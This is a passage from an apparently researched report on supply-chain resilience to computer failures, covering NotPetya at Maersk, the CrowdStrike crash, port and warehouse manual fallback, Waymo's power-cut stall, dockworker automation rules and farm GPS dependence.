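Rotterdam is the most useful comparison because Maersk had an older terminal and a fully automated one in the same port, and NotPetya hit both. Staff partly reopened the older terminal after three days. Its cranes worked independently of the failed computers, so people could handle containers manually, according to DutchNews' *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017). At the automated terminal, only one ship berthed between 28 June and 6 July. Maersk and its partner MSC moved a transatlantic service to a competitor's terminal in Rotterdam and didn't bring it back until late September, according to World Maritime News' *2M Partners Resume TA3 Calls at APMT Rotterdam* (2017). Two terminals are a small sample, and Maersk may have repaired one first for unrelated reasons, but staff at the automated terminal didn't have the option of handling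 containers manually.

Elsewhere, employees phoned ships and customers and improvised with Twitter, sticky notes and WhatsApp groups based on their usual jobs. They gave priority to refrigerated containers, whose contents would spoil first. Maersk and MSC, which shared space on each other's ships, found other ways to exchange loading lists and plans for where each container should go on board. MSC's *Customer Update* (2017) said this had little effect on arrival times. Near Mumbai, Maersk redirected some traffic to another port where it also ran a terminal, according to UNCTAD's *Case Study 16*.

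Maersk's chairman later told the World Economic Forum that volume had fallen by only 20%, and that staff had handled the other 80% manually. Ti Insight quotes him as saying that the company reinstalled its systems over ten days. The 20% figure is plausible, because losing that much for ten days would reduce a 92-day quarter's volume by about 2.2%, and Maersk's shipping line blamed its recovery from the attack for a 2.5% fall from July to September. CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, which reproduces the company's statement, adds that container volumes worldwide grew by 5% in that quarter, so Maersk may have lost more than 2.5% compared with what it would otherwise have carried. The effect also varied widely between places, and the automated terminal in Rotterdam handled almost nothing for over a week.

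### How Maersk rebuilt its computers

Adam Banks, Maersk's head of technology, decided to shut down the whole network before he knew what was attacking it. The shutdown took six to eight hours. If Powell is right that most of the damage happened in seven minutes, this was too late to prevent it. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. Maersk chose not to start its backup system because managers feared the malware would infect that too.

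Microsoft found a way to undo the encryption, but only one machine at a time, so Banks chose to rebuild everything from a clean copy of Windows. He first needed Active Directory, the database a Windows network uses to identify its users and machines and control what each may do. Without it, newly installed laptops couldn't work together as a network. NotPetya had destroyed both Maersk's main Active Directory and the backup, because both were online.

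One copy of Maersk's directory survived in Lagos because a power cut had shut down the server there before the malware could reach it. An administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected him and the drive. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks says this shortened the recovery by up to four weeks. Rebuilding the directory still took nine days. Powell later said a company should aim to do it in 24 hours, because it can't repair anything else until the directory is working.

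Maersk had backups of much of its other data, and its mainframes and Linux computers had escaped infection. But the index of what each backup contained was on an infected server, so staff could not use it to find the data.

About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Banks's own team for the recovery, and sales staff learned to set up computers so that engineers could do harder work. Maersk planned to send out the new software on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Instead, its partners sent the software over their own networks to local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks.

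Accounts of how long Maersk's recovery took differ because they measure different things. *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reported that the company reopened its key applications on 3 July. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, Banks says that Maersk restored all its global applications in two weeks and rebuilt its laptops in four, having lost as many as 49,000. He has also said that the business wasn't fully back online for three months. The return of the applications probably mattered most to customers waiting for containers.

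Maersk put the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million, including lost business. In 2025, Banks put it at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. He may have counted later spending on better systems. The lower figure seems more reliable for the stoppage itself, since Maersk gave it to investors within months of the attack.

Neither figure includes customers' losses. One large European retailer depended on Maersk for nearly all its shipments and, according to Powell, risked running out of clothes to sell. Its only buffer was the stock already in its shops and warehouses.

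### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the failure on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, whose security software watches computers for signs of an attack, sent the update to its customers. More than 8 million Windows machines crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. They were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and other large organisations.

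CrowdStrike's software on each computer, called a sensor, compares the computer's activity with patterns that suggest an attack. The company can send new patterns several times a day without changing the sensor's code. In February 2024 it introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

This did no harm for five months. Every pattern had a wildcard in the last field, which matched anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. On 19 July, one of two new patterns required something specific in field 21. The sensor looked for a 21st value and tried to read past the end of its list, into memory it shouldn't have accessed. When an ordinary program does this, usually only that program crashes. But this part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole machine.

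Several safeguards could have caught the mistake. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that the program that checked new patterns assumed the sensor would supply 21 values, and that the company's tests had used wildcards in the last field. The sensor also didn't check that a value existed before reading it. CrowdStrike didn't release the patterns in stages either. If it had sent them to 1% of machines first and waited an hour, it would probably have seen those machines go offline and stopped the release. It now releases patterns in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

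CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help most of the machines that had already crashed. Its software loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that also loads early, so an affected computer tended to crash again before it could download the correction. In most cases, somebody had to start the computer in a special recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

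If a company had 10,000 affected computers and each took a technician 15 minutes to fix, the repairs would take 2,500 hours. Fifty technicians working eight-hour days would need just over six days, plus the time to reach machines in airports, shops and warehouses. A remote fix could have reached all 10,000 within minutes.

By 24 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level in the week before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By 29 July it was about 99%, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they make the repair of the affected machines look somewhat faster than it was.

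The disruption was most visible at airlines, which cancelled about 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. This also delayed freight, because passenger planes carry much of the world's air cargo. Most large American airlines recovered within two or three days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at around $500 million. Many of Delta's computers were working again well before its flights returned to normal. The program that matched crews to flights had fallen behind, and Delta, like Maersk, had lost track of resources it still had. It no longer had an accurate picture of where its pilots and cabin crew were.

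Freight on land and at sea was disrupted less. A large container terminal in Gdańsk asked customers to stop sending it containers, and FedEx and UPS reported disruption, although UPS's planes kept flying. Most ports and delivery firms were working again within hours or a few days. They hadn't lost their records, and deleting one file made each computer usable again.

### Other stoppages since 2021

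Cyber-attacks caused all the stoppages in the table below, although in several cases the company stopped its own systems to contain the attack.

| Case | What failed | How long | What still moved, and how people coped | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transnet, South Africa, July 2021 | Container-tracking system at the main ports, including Durban | About a week; Transnet suspended its contractual obligations for 11 days | Staff recorded cargo by hand and handled much less than usual | No reliable total |
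| Port of Nagoya, Japan, July 2023 | One system shared by the port's container terminals | About two and a half days | Lorries could hardly deliver or collect containers until staff restored the system | No reliable total |
| DP World Australia, November 2023 | Internet connection, which the company cut after finding an intruder | Three days, then a week to clear the backlog | Cranes could unload ships, but lorries couldn't collect; about 30,000 containers waited | No reliable total |
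| Blue Yonder, United States, November 2024 | Software that retailers rented for warehouses and staff schedules | Days to weeks, depending on the customer | The supermarket Morrisons used a backup process for fresh food; Starbucks managers recorded working hours by hand | No reliable total |
| United Natural Foods, United States, June 2025 | A food wholesaler's ordering and delivery systems | About three weeks to restore the main systems | Staff shipped some orders using manual workarounds | $350–400 million in lost sales |
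| Asahi, Japan, from September 2025 | A drinks company's ordering and shipping systems | A few days at its breweries; about two months for electronic orders | Staff took orders by phone and fax; October sales were about 90% of the previous year's for alcohol and 60% for soft drinks | No reliable total |
| Jaguar Land Rover, Britain, from September 2025 | Factory and business systems | About five weeks | The company made no cars in Britain | About £1.9 billion across the British economy |

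The lengths of the stoppages aren't strictly comparable, because a port that reopens its gate at a tenth of its usual speed could be counted as running again or as barely starting to recover. The table also probably makes computer failures look more damaging than they typically are, because it leaves out firms that switched to a backup so smoothly that nobody wrote about them.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses such attacks, estimated that the one on Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion. Much of that cost fell on suppliers and dealers. The suppliers' own computers were fine, but a firm that makes seats for one car company has no other buyer for them when that company stops production.

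### Why some stoppages lasted longer than others

Recovery time depended more on the state of the records than on the state of the machinery. DP World still had its data and only had to check that it was safe to reconnect, so its terminals restarted in three days. Maersk had to rebuild the directory that all its other Windows systems relied on, which took nine days even with an intact copy from Lagos.

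Records of goods are also hard to restore because they change constantly. Suppose a terminal moves 4,500 containers a day, which was typical for Maersk's site at Port Elizabeth, and its last good backup is twelve hours old. The restored system would be missing roughly 2,250 container movements. Staff would have to correct the records from paper notes or by walking around the yard to check. After a ten-day outage, they would also have to enter records of ten days of manual work. Asahi's breweries restarted long before its electronic ordering did, partly because a brewery can make beer without knowing which shop will get it.

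A backup helps only if whatever destroyed the original can't reach it. Maersk had a second Active Directory, which would have been enough if a server had caught fire, but it was on the same network and NotPetya destroyed both. The copy in Lagos survived because it happened to be offline. A company can plan for this by keeping a recent copy on a disconnected drive and regularly practising restoring it.

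Some of the stoppages were partly voluntary. DP World stopped its terminals by disconnecting them, although the intruder had never encrypted its systems. That may still have been a good decision. For example, if disconnecting costs $5 million a day for three days, and staying connected carries a 20% risk of an attack that would cost $200 million, then disconnecting costs $15 million and avoids an expected loss of $40 million. A company with a good manual procedure can disconnect sooner because doing so costs it less. A company without one may wait for more evidence, but at Maersk even a seven-minute wait was too long.

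When a shared supplier fails, many customers fail at once. Blue Yonder's customers in several countries had trouble in the same week, and the failure of one system stopped container traffic across the port of Nagoya. Help is also harder to find when many companies need it together. Maersk could borrow thousands of technicians after NotPetya, but the attack hit about 7,000 companies by the count of Maersk's chief executive, and they couldn't all have borrowed that many. In Rotterdam, Maersk could send ships to a competitor because NotPetya had hit only one of the three large container companies in that part of the port. If all three had used the same failed software, Maersk would have had nowhere nearby to send its ships.

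### What can be inferred about AI?

The CrowdStrike crash was an ordinary failure that people could easily mistake for an AI failure, because the company's sensor contains learned models that detect attacks. The crash came from a missing value in a conventional program. The faulty patterns were separate from the learned models, and removing those models would not have prevented the crash.

These stoppages don't show how much harm a port or wholesaler would suffer if it lost only its AI. The harm could be serious if a learned model decided where each container went in the yard and nobody had kept a simpler method ready. But the terminal would still have its records, which Maersk's staff missed most.

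AI would probably be exposed to the same kinds of failure, because learned models run on ordinary computers and an attack like NotPetya would stop them too. If many companies rented a model from one supplier, a bad update could affect them all on the same morning, as CrowdStrike's did. Repair might be easier in one respect, because a trained model is a file that usually stays the same between updates. A company that had kept last month's version could go back to it without reconstructing a day's container movements.

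A faulty model might be harder to notice than an outage. When the screens went blank at Maersk, staff knew within minutes that they had to work another way. If a model began sending one container in fifty to the wrong place, every screen would still look normal. The terminal might run like that for days, and the model's mistakes would then be in its records and in any backups made during that time.

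## Can automated warehouses, ports and freight networks go back to manual operation?

Most automated warehouses, ports and freight networks could go back to manual operation, but usually at a fraction of their normal speed, and some of the newest designs would need their machines modified first. In manual reversion, people take over the physical work and the decisions after an automated operation's control system fails. They need a record of where the goods are, a way to reach them, equipment that a person can drive, and enough trained staff. If any one of these is missing, the others don't help much. After the NotPetya cyberattack, for example, Maersk still had cranes and people to work them, but had lost its records.

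| What people need | Warehouse with handheld scanners | Warehouse served by robots | Terminal with automated cranes and driverless carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the goods | A recent printed list | A recent copy of the database, because software chooses where each item goes | A recent copy of the yard plan and the ships' loading lists |
| Physical access | Ordinary aisles | Only the outer shelves or top bins | A fenced yard, which people can enter once the machines are locked |
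| Equipment a person can drive | Trolleys and forklifts | Often nothing that can get the inner shelves or lower bins out | Only machines with a cab or local controls |
| Trained staff | Already at work | Far fewer than manual picking needs | Few or no drivers |

### Warehouses

In a conventional warehouse, workers use handheld scanners to see which shelf to visit and to record what they take. If the system fails, a list of locations printed an hour earlier will still be right for most products. Staff can work from the printed list and type in the changes later, as long as they can also get the customers' orders.

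Many Amazon warehouses use a different design, in which robots drive under free-standing shelves and carry them to workers at the edge of the floor. The shelves stand in solid blocks, with no aisles for people. Software assigns each product to wherever there is room, so even a worker who has been there for ten years wouldn't know where to find a particular item.

The British online grocer Ocado stores its goods in stacks of bins beneath a grid the size of three football pitches. More than 1,700 robots drive over the grid and lift bins out, and they can pick a 50-item order in about five minutes, according to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*. To reach a bin near the bottom, a robot first has to move the ones above it, and a person doing the same job would need lifting gear and a safe place to stand.

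In July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, near London, and started a fire. The site handled up to 150,000 orders a week, and Ocado said the fire had damaged less than 1% of the storage grid, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. But the company had to cancel thousands of orders or send them to other sites, The Grocer reported. Ocado relied on its other warehouses rather than manual picking. A fire that forced 800 staff to leave would also have stopped a conventional warehouse, so the incident doesn't show how Erith would have coped with a software failure.

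A hypothetical warehouse shows how much difference the robots make. It ships 4,000 orders an hour with three items in each, so its staff have to pick 12,000 items. Robots bring the shelves to 40 workers, who each pick 300 items an hour. Then the robots stop. Suppose the staff have a good paper record and can walk to every shelf, which is generous. Because they now spend most of their time walking, each picks only 75 items an hour:

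orders per hour = staff × items picked per person-hour / items per order = 40 × 75 / 3 = 1,000

The warehouse needs 160 pickers to fill its normal 4,000 orders and has only 40, so it is down to a quarter of its usual output. If it moved another 40 people over from packing and the office, and they picked just as fast, it would reach 2,000 orders.

Extra staff wouldn't help with shelves that nobody can reach. If people can reach only 60% of the products, and each order contains three products chosen at random, the chance that they can complete an order is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The warehouse could then fill only about 860 of the 4,000 orders arriving each hour. Large grocery orders are even more sensitive to missing products. With 50 items in each order, losing access to 1% of products would leave about 40% of orders incomplete, unless customers accepted substitutes.

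The backlog can last much longer than the failure. If the warehouse fills 1,000 orders an hour for 16 hours a day, it falls 48,000 orders behind each day, or 144,000 after three days. If the repaired system works 10% faster than new orders arrive, it clears 6,400 orders of the backlog a day and takes more than three weeks to catch up. In practice, many customers would cancel and buy elsewhere.

### Container terminals

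At a container terminal, large cranes on the quay lift containers off the ship, vehicles carry them to the yard, and yard cranes stack them ready for a lorry, train or another ship. Some terminals use straddle carriers instead, tall machines that drive over a container, pick it up and can also stack it.

*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes semi-automated equipment from equipment that runs without an operator. On a semi-automated crane, a worker guides the container through the last few inches, either from the cab or from a desk elsewhere. Working from a desk is safer but depends on a video link, so if the terminal's network fails, even a trained operator may not be able to see the container. Someone would then have to use controls on the crane itself, if it has any.

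Driverless carriers are harder to replace because many have no cab. A conventional terminal might use eight tractor drivers for each quay crane, according to *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*, a page on the website of the textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*. At that rate, a berth with five cranes would need 40 drivers per shift, or 120 for three shifts a day. A fully automated terminal that lost its carriers would have to find all 120 drivers and 40 tractors. Automation cuts labour by 50 to 60% for each quay crane, according to the same page, so the terminal's own staff wouldn't come close to filling these jobs.

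The port of Auckland, New Zealand, has gone back to drivers. It began using 27 automated straddle carriers in 2020 but kept 24 manual ones, Port Technology reported. When an automated carrier missed a turn, went over a low wall and hit a container, the port took all 27 out of service while it investigated, according to Forkliftaction's *Auckland port automation failure*. Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* describes a software fault that made a carrier's load hit a stacked container. The port stopped automated work because the fault might recur, and did more of the work manually to keep freight moving.

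In June 2022 the port abandoned automation. Its chief executive said the software was slow and unstable, and that nobody could say when it would be ready for the whole terminal, according to a report on Newstalk ZB. The port wrote off NZ$65 million, mainly for software and guidance systems. The carriers were still usable because engineers could fit them with driver's cabs.

The chief executive estimated that fitting the cabs would cost about NZ$16 million, or roughly NZ$600,000 for each carrier, according to the NZ Herald. The manufacturer converted one in Europe first to test the design, and the port planned to finish the rest within the next 18 months. Daily Cargo News' *Port of Auckland beats expectations* lists the conversion of all 27 among the port's achievements for the year to June 2025, about three years after the decision. The port also hired 60 to 70 more people. Layoffs made in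 anticipation of automation had already left it short of workers when imports surged during the pandemic.

Auckland could take its time because it had other carriers, and a port in an emergency would probably work faster. But it still could not add cabs to a whole fleet in the few days that most customers' stocks last. A port that wants both driverless carriers and a manual fallback has to buy machines with driver controls or keep some older ones working.

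### How much is automated, and where AI comes in

Designs like these are still a minority at ports. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some automated equipment, out of about 850 of comparable size and function. These 76 make up 9% of the terminals but 14.7% of the total area, because large terminals are more likely to automate. Area is only a rough guide to how many containers a terminal handles.

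At 50 of those 76 terminals, only the stacking of containers in the yard is automated, and people still drive the vehicles. The other 26, about 3% of the world's main terminals, also have automated vehicles and would have the most trouble reverting to manual operation. Their share is growing. Terminals that also have automated or remote-controlled quay cranes have been the fastest-growing group since 2021, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface*.

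Automated warehouses are harder to count, because a conveyor belt and a fleet of robots might both qualify as automation. Amazon, which runs some of the largest operations, said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots in more than 300 facilities. It employed about 1.56 million people at the time, most of them in warehouses. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that robots would soon outnumber people in Amazon's warehouses.

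Much of this automation involves no AI. A yard crane can follow fixed rules, and a terminal or warehouse database is ordinary software. GAO found that as of June 2023, five of the ten largest American container ports had at least one terminal using AI or machine learning, as did all ten of the foreign ports it selected. Terminals can use AI to plan schedules and decide where to send equipment. These figures probably overstate how common AI was, since a port counted even if only one of its terminals used it, but use may have grown in the three years since.

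Amazon's DeepFleet comes closer to controlling machines. This generative AI model coordinates the routes of the company's warehouse robots and is meant to prevent congestion. Amazon estimated that it would make the robots' travel 10% more efficient, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Amazon had only just introduced DeepFleet when it made the estimate, which doesn't measure how many parcels leave the building.

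DeepFleet is an AI controller because its output shapes where machines go, but Amazon ran warehouse robots for more than a decade before it had the model. If Amazon can still switch to the older routing software, losing DeepFleet would undo the roughly 10% gain it brought. Losing all the routing software would stop the robots. So Amazon probably depends heavily on automation in these buildings and only a little on DeepFleet.

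Ocado may depend more on AI. Ingenia describes a machine-learning system that plans every robot's movements many steps ahead. An engineer told the magazine that the warehouse could never reach the required output if the robots moved independently and dodged one another. A simpler central program might keep the robots working at a lower speed, but only if Ocado had one ready.

Warehouses also use machine-learning models to forecast demand, and these forecasts determine how much stock to order and where to keep it. If the forecasts stopped, a manager could order what sold last week or in the same month last year. The company would run out of some products and buy too much of others, but it would have days or weeks to notice.

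### Lorries, trains and freight brokers

Delivery companies use software to decide which van takes which parcels, and in what order. The software relies mostly on mathematical optimisation, although learned models can help predict traffic and how long each stop will take. Fifteen stops can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion ways, so no dispatcher can check them all, but a driver who knows the area can find a reasonable route. If planning by hand made every round take 15% longer, a firm would deliver about 13% fewer parcels in the same hours.

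Freight brokers find lorries for companies that have goods to move. Some now use AI agents that read emailed requests, quote prices and phone hauliers to book lorries. If the agents stopped working, brokers could make the calls themselves, and regular customers could ring a haulier directly. But a firm that had reduced its staff would struggle to arrange as many loads. For example, if it had 100 brokers left, and each could arrange 25 loads a day with agents but only ten by phone, it would go from 2,500 loads a day to 1,000.

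Railways have an older and more formal manual procedure. A dispatcher normally controls signals and points (the movable rails at a junction) remotely, while separate safety equipment follows fixed rules to prevent conflicting routes. If the dispatching computer fails, the signals should stay at stop. The dispatcher can then authorise one train at a time by radio, and the driver repeats the instruction back to avoid mistakes. This is slow, and somebody may have to set the points by hand, but the trains already have drivers on board.

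A driverless lorry has nobody in it to take over. Some models have an ordinary cab, so the operator could send a driver to each one, but a recovery vehicle would have to tow those without a cab. Even with cabs, a large fleet would need more drivers than lorries. If 100 driverless lorries each run 20 hours a day, they do 2,000 hours of driving. American rules generally limit a lorry driver to 11 hours of driving per shift, so the same work would take about 182 drivers every day, not counting cover for days off. Driverless lorries still carry a tiny share of freight, so for now a customer could hire an ordinary haulier instead, but that would become harder if drivers left the trade.

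### A fleet that stopped in the street

A driverless fleet can get stuck even when its own computers are working. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

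Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, and that a backlog formed because so many requests came at once. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which could have made it harder for cars to reach the remote staff.

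Waymo hasn't said how many requests there were, but a made-up example shows how quickly such a system can fail. If 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 40 a minute. At ten requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If every car then needs help with the same problem and requests rise to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

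Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if each remote worker sees only one car's problem. Waymo suspended its service a little after 7 p.m. and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). In the meantime, it told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in groups.

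Waymo says the dark signals were the main cause of the gridlock. This seems plausible, because police had to direct traffic at junctions and human drivers were stuck too. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy is to give the cars more information about outages so that they can act more decisively. The cars should then request confirmation less often, which makes the fleet depend less on remote staff and more on its software.

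The stoppage is a warning that automated freight needs a fallback that still works in a disaster. Remote staff are a reasonable backup when one lorry gets stuck, but a poor one when an earthquake strands a thousand and damages the phone network. Lorries that stop on a main road could also delay the people sent to move them.

### Dockworkers' limits on automation

Some ports keep human workers because a union insists on it. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. The union settled pay first and did not reach an agreement on automation until January 2025. The six-year contract runs to September 2030, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it (Schuler, 2025, *Done Deal*).

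The contract, published by the employers' group USMX, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated quay cranes. Yard cranes may be operated remotely, but a terminal must provide at least one operator for each newly installed crane whenever it is serving ships and lorries at the same time. An employer must agree staffing with the union before bringing in other technology that affects jobs, and an arbitrator decides if they can't agree. A terminal that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day.

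The number of operators matters because one person can otherwise look after several cranes. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes workers at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, who lift and place containers by video, switching between cranes that travel part of the way on their own. On the West Coast, where a different union's agreement applies, some cranes need no operator. That union has bargained over repairs instead, and S&P Global reported that a tentative agreement set the number of mechanics at automated terminals.

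The ILA says it accepts technology that improves safety and efficiency, but only when "a human being remains at the helm". It argues that even partial automation replaces jobs, and that no machine is more productive than skilled workers. Employers replied during the negotiations that the union's terms would "move our industry backward" (USMX, 2024), and that ports short of land could grow only by stacking containers more densely.

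The employers' main evidence, in USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024), is a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with its old equipment. After it installed modern yard cranes, its volume nearly doubled and its daily workforce rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200. USMX chose this example, and growing trade may explain part of the growth. The terminal also apparently needed about as many workers per container as before, so the example doesn't show what happens when one person operates several cranes. Employers eventually gave up their automation demands in return for new wording on technology, according to Lloyd's List (2025).

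Strikes are part of the disagreement. Labor Notes says employers want automated equipment partly to reduce the effect of industrial action. In Emerson's terms, workers have less power when their employer can use a machine to get the work done instead. But if nobody can run the terminal without its software, whoever supplies and maintains that software gains some of the power the dockworkers lost.

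The contract was written to protect jobs, but it also leaves these ports better able to return to manual operation. Because it bans remote quay cranes, an operator can still unload a ship from the cab when the terminal's network is down. The yard would be a bigger problem, because the operators of remote yard cranes would be at work but might have no way to control the machines. The contract's rules on new technology don't require terminals to practise working without these cranes.

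## How much food production depends on AI-driven farming?

Very little of the world's food depends on AI at present. Most smart farming uses satellite positioning and fixed rules, and where a machine contains a learned model, the farmer can usually do the same job without it, though more crudely. Food production depends far more on fuel, fertiliser and electricity. Few of the controllers in barns and greenhouses need AI, although animals or plants can die within hours if a controller fails.

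Precision agriculture uses positioning, sensors and software to tailor treatment to each part of a field or each animal. Its technologies would fail in very different ways.

| Technology | What the farmer can do if it stops | Rough time before serious harm | Does it use a learned model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided steering | Steer by hand, if the equipment allows it | Days during planting, longer at other times | Usually not |
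| Yield maps and variable-rate application | Treat the whole field alike | A season or more | Not necessarily; some advice comes from one |
| Camera-guided spraying and weeding | Spray the whole field, or weed more slowly | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Milking robots | Milk with other equipment | Under a day | Sometimes, to find teats or spot illness |
| Greenhouse climate control | Set heating, vents and watering by hand | Less than an hour to a day | Sometimes, to choose settings |
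| Barn ventilation | Switch to a thermostat, or open the sides | Minutes to hours | Rarely |

A yield monitor measures grain as a combine harvester collects it, and software turns the measurements into a map. The farmer can then program a spreader to put more fertiliser on some parts of the field than others. Suppose half a field needs 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare and the other half needs 160 kg. Without the map, the farmer might spread 130 kg everywhere, which is 30 kg too much for one half and 30 kg too little for the other. The field would still produce a crop, but a slightly smaller one.

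Farmers have been able to buy yield monitors and variable-rate spreaders since the 1990s, according to GAO's *Benefits and Challenges for Technology Adoption and Use*. Two newer machines on GAO's list rely on machine learning. Targeted sprayers use it to treat particular spots instead of the whole field, and mechanical weeders use it to start and stop their blades so they don't damage the crop.

If a targeted sprayer's cameras or model failed, the farmer could go back to spraying everything but might struggle to get enough herbicide. A farm that normally sprays 40% of its land would need two and a half times its usual amount, possibly in the same week as every neighbour with the same machine. An organic farm with an automated weeder would have a harder time, because it can't use most herbicides and would have to find people to weed.

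### How many farms use these tools?

The answer depends heavily on what one counts. In 2023, 27% of American farms and ranches used precision agriculture, up from 25% in 2021, according to FERN's *GAO: Many barriers to precision agriculture beyond cost*. The share was above 50% in the leading corn, wheat, soybean and hog states.

Large farms use precision agriculture much more than small ones, and they grow much more of the food. In 2023, 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones used automatic steering, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. The share of land is also higher than the 27% of farms suggests. The USDA Economic Research Service found that automatic steering covered 58.4% of corn acres in 2016, 55.9% of winter wheat in 2017, 54.5% of soybeans in 2018 and 64.5% of cotton in 2019.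 A more recent estimate for all planted land is about 70%. McFadden, Njuki and Griffin (2023), in *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*, found that farmers used satellite positioning on only 40% of all farm and ranch land in 2019, but that total includes much pasture, which lowers the share.

These figures mostly describe steering, so they are weak evidence of AI use. Farmers used some other precision tools on only 5 to 25% of the land planted with wheat, cotton, sorghum and rice, according to a webinar on USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*. Muirhead's *USDA: Precision technology adoption higher in crops than livestock* reports that adoption is lower for livestock than for crops.

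A world average is hard to work out because surveys in other countries measure different things, but it must be well below the American one. Farms smaller than two hectares grow roughly a third of the world's food, and most have no guided tractors or camera sprayers. Some of their owners get weather forecasts or advice by phone that a machine-learning model may have produced, but they could still plant without them.

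### What guidance is worth, and what losing it costs

Satellite guidance was worth only a few dollars an acre when farmers first adopted it. Without it, drivers overlap their passes to avoid leaving gaps. The agricultural economist Terry Griffin and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that reducing this overlap was worth $3 an acre because planting finished sooner, or $12 if the farmer used the time saved to farm more land. Griffin cites both figures in *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (farmdoc daily, 2024). An acre of corn earned roughly $300 when the estimates were made, so the gain was about 1 to 4% of revenue.

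The benefit is larger for a few crops. Peanuts grow underground, and the farmer has to dig them up along exactly the rows where they were planted. Yields were 11% lower when drivers steered the digging by hand than when they used automatic guidance, according to a study cited in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025).

In 2010, Griffin estimated that a season without satellite guidance would cost Midwestern farms up to $500 million, assuming that they would lose what they had gained from guidance. He and his colleagues now reject this method because farms have since reorganised around guidance.

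Planters are the clearest example of dependence on guidance systems. Older planters have an arm on each side that scratches a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. Guidance made the arms unnecessary, so manufacturers left them off and built wider planters. If guidance fails on one of these, the driver has no line to follow. Going back to the old method would require the old equipment, which the farm may have sold.

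### The solar storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, the strongest solar storm in about twenty years reached Earth while many Midwestern farmers were planting corn. The storm is the best test so far of what happens when farms lose satellite guidance.

A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals pass through the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air that slows them slightly. Receivers are designed for an even layer, but the May 2024 solar storm made it patchy. Researchers at Boston University measured the effect with almost 100 receivers fixed to the ground, so any movement the receivers recorded was an error, according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025). In the central states the errors reached 70 metres. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, and smaller errors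 continued for up to two days.

Farm equipment normally corrects for such errors. A base station at a precisely known location measures the error in its satellite position and sends a correction to the tractor. This works best when the signals to the station and the tractor pass through similar air, which may not happen during a storm. According to Griffin and colleagues, farmers reported more trouble with corrections from a single radio tower or the free service designed for aircraft than with corrections from networks of stations or paid satellite services.

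Farms typically lost usable guidance for about four hours that afternoon and evening. Drivers reported that their steering jolted or froze, according to *How the sun threatens your nuts*. Many assumed their tractor had broken until they called friends. Michelle O'Connor, who grows corn in Minnesota, told MPR News that her John Deere machine has no switch for planting manually (*Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, 2026).

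Other farms kept planting, but in crooked rows. They also lost section control, which shuts off individual planter rows over ground that is already sown. A person can't do this quickly enough by hand, so some farmers may have stopped to avoid wasting seed. Combine harvesters would have been less affected because they can follow the standing crop, though they couldn't have recorded where each part of the yield came from.

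Griffin and colleagues estimated the cost with a simple formula:

bushels lost per farm = yield penalty per acre × acres planted per hour × hours lost

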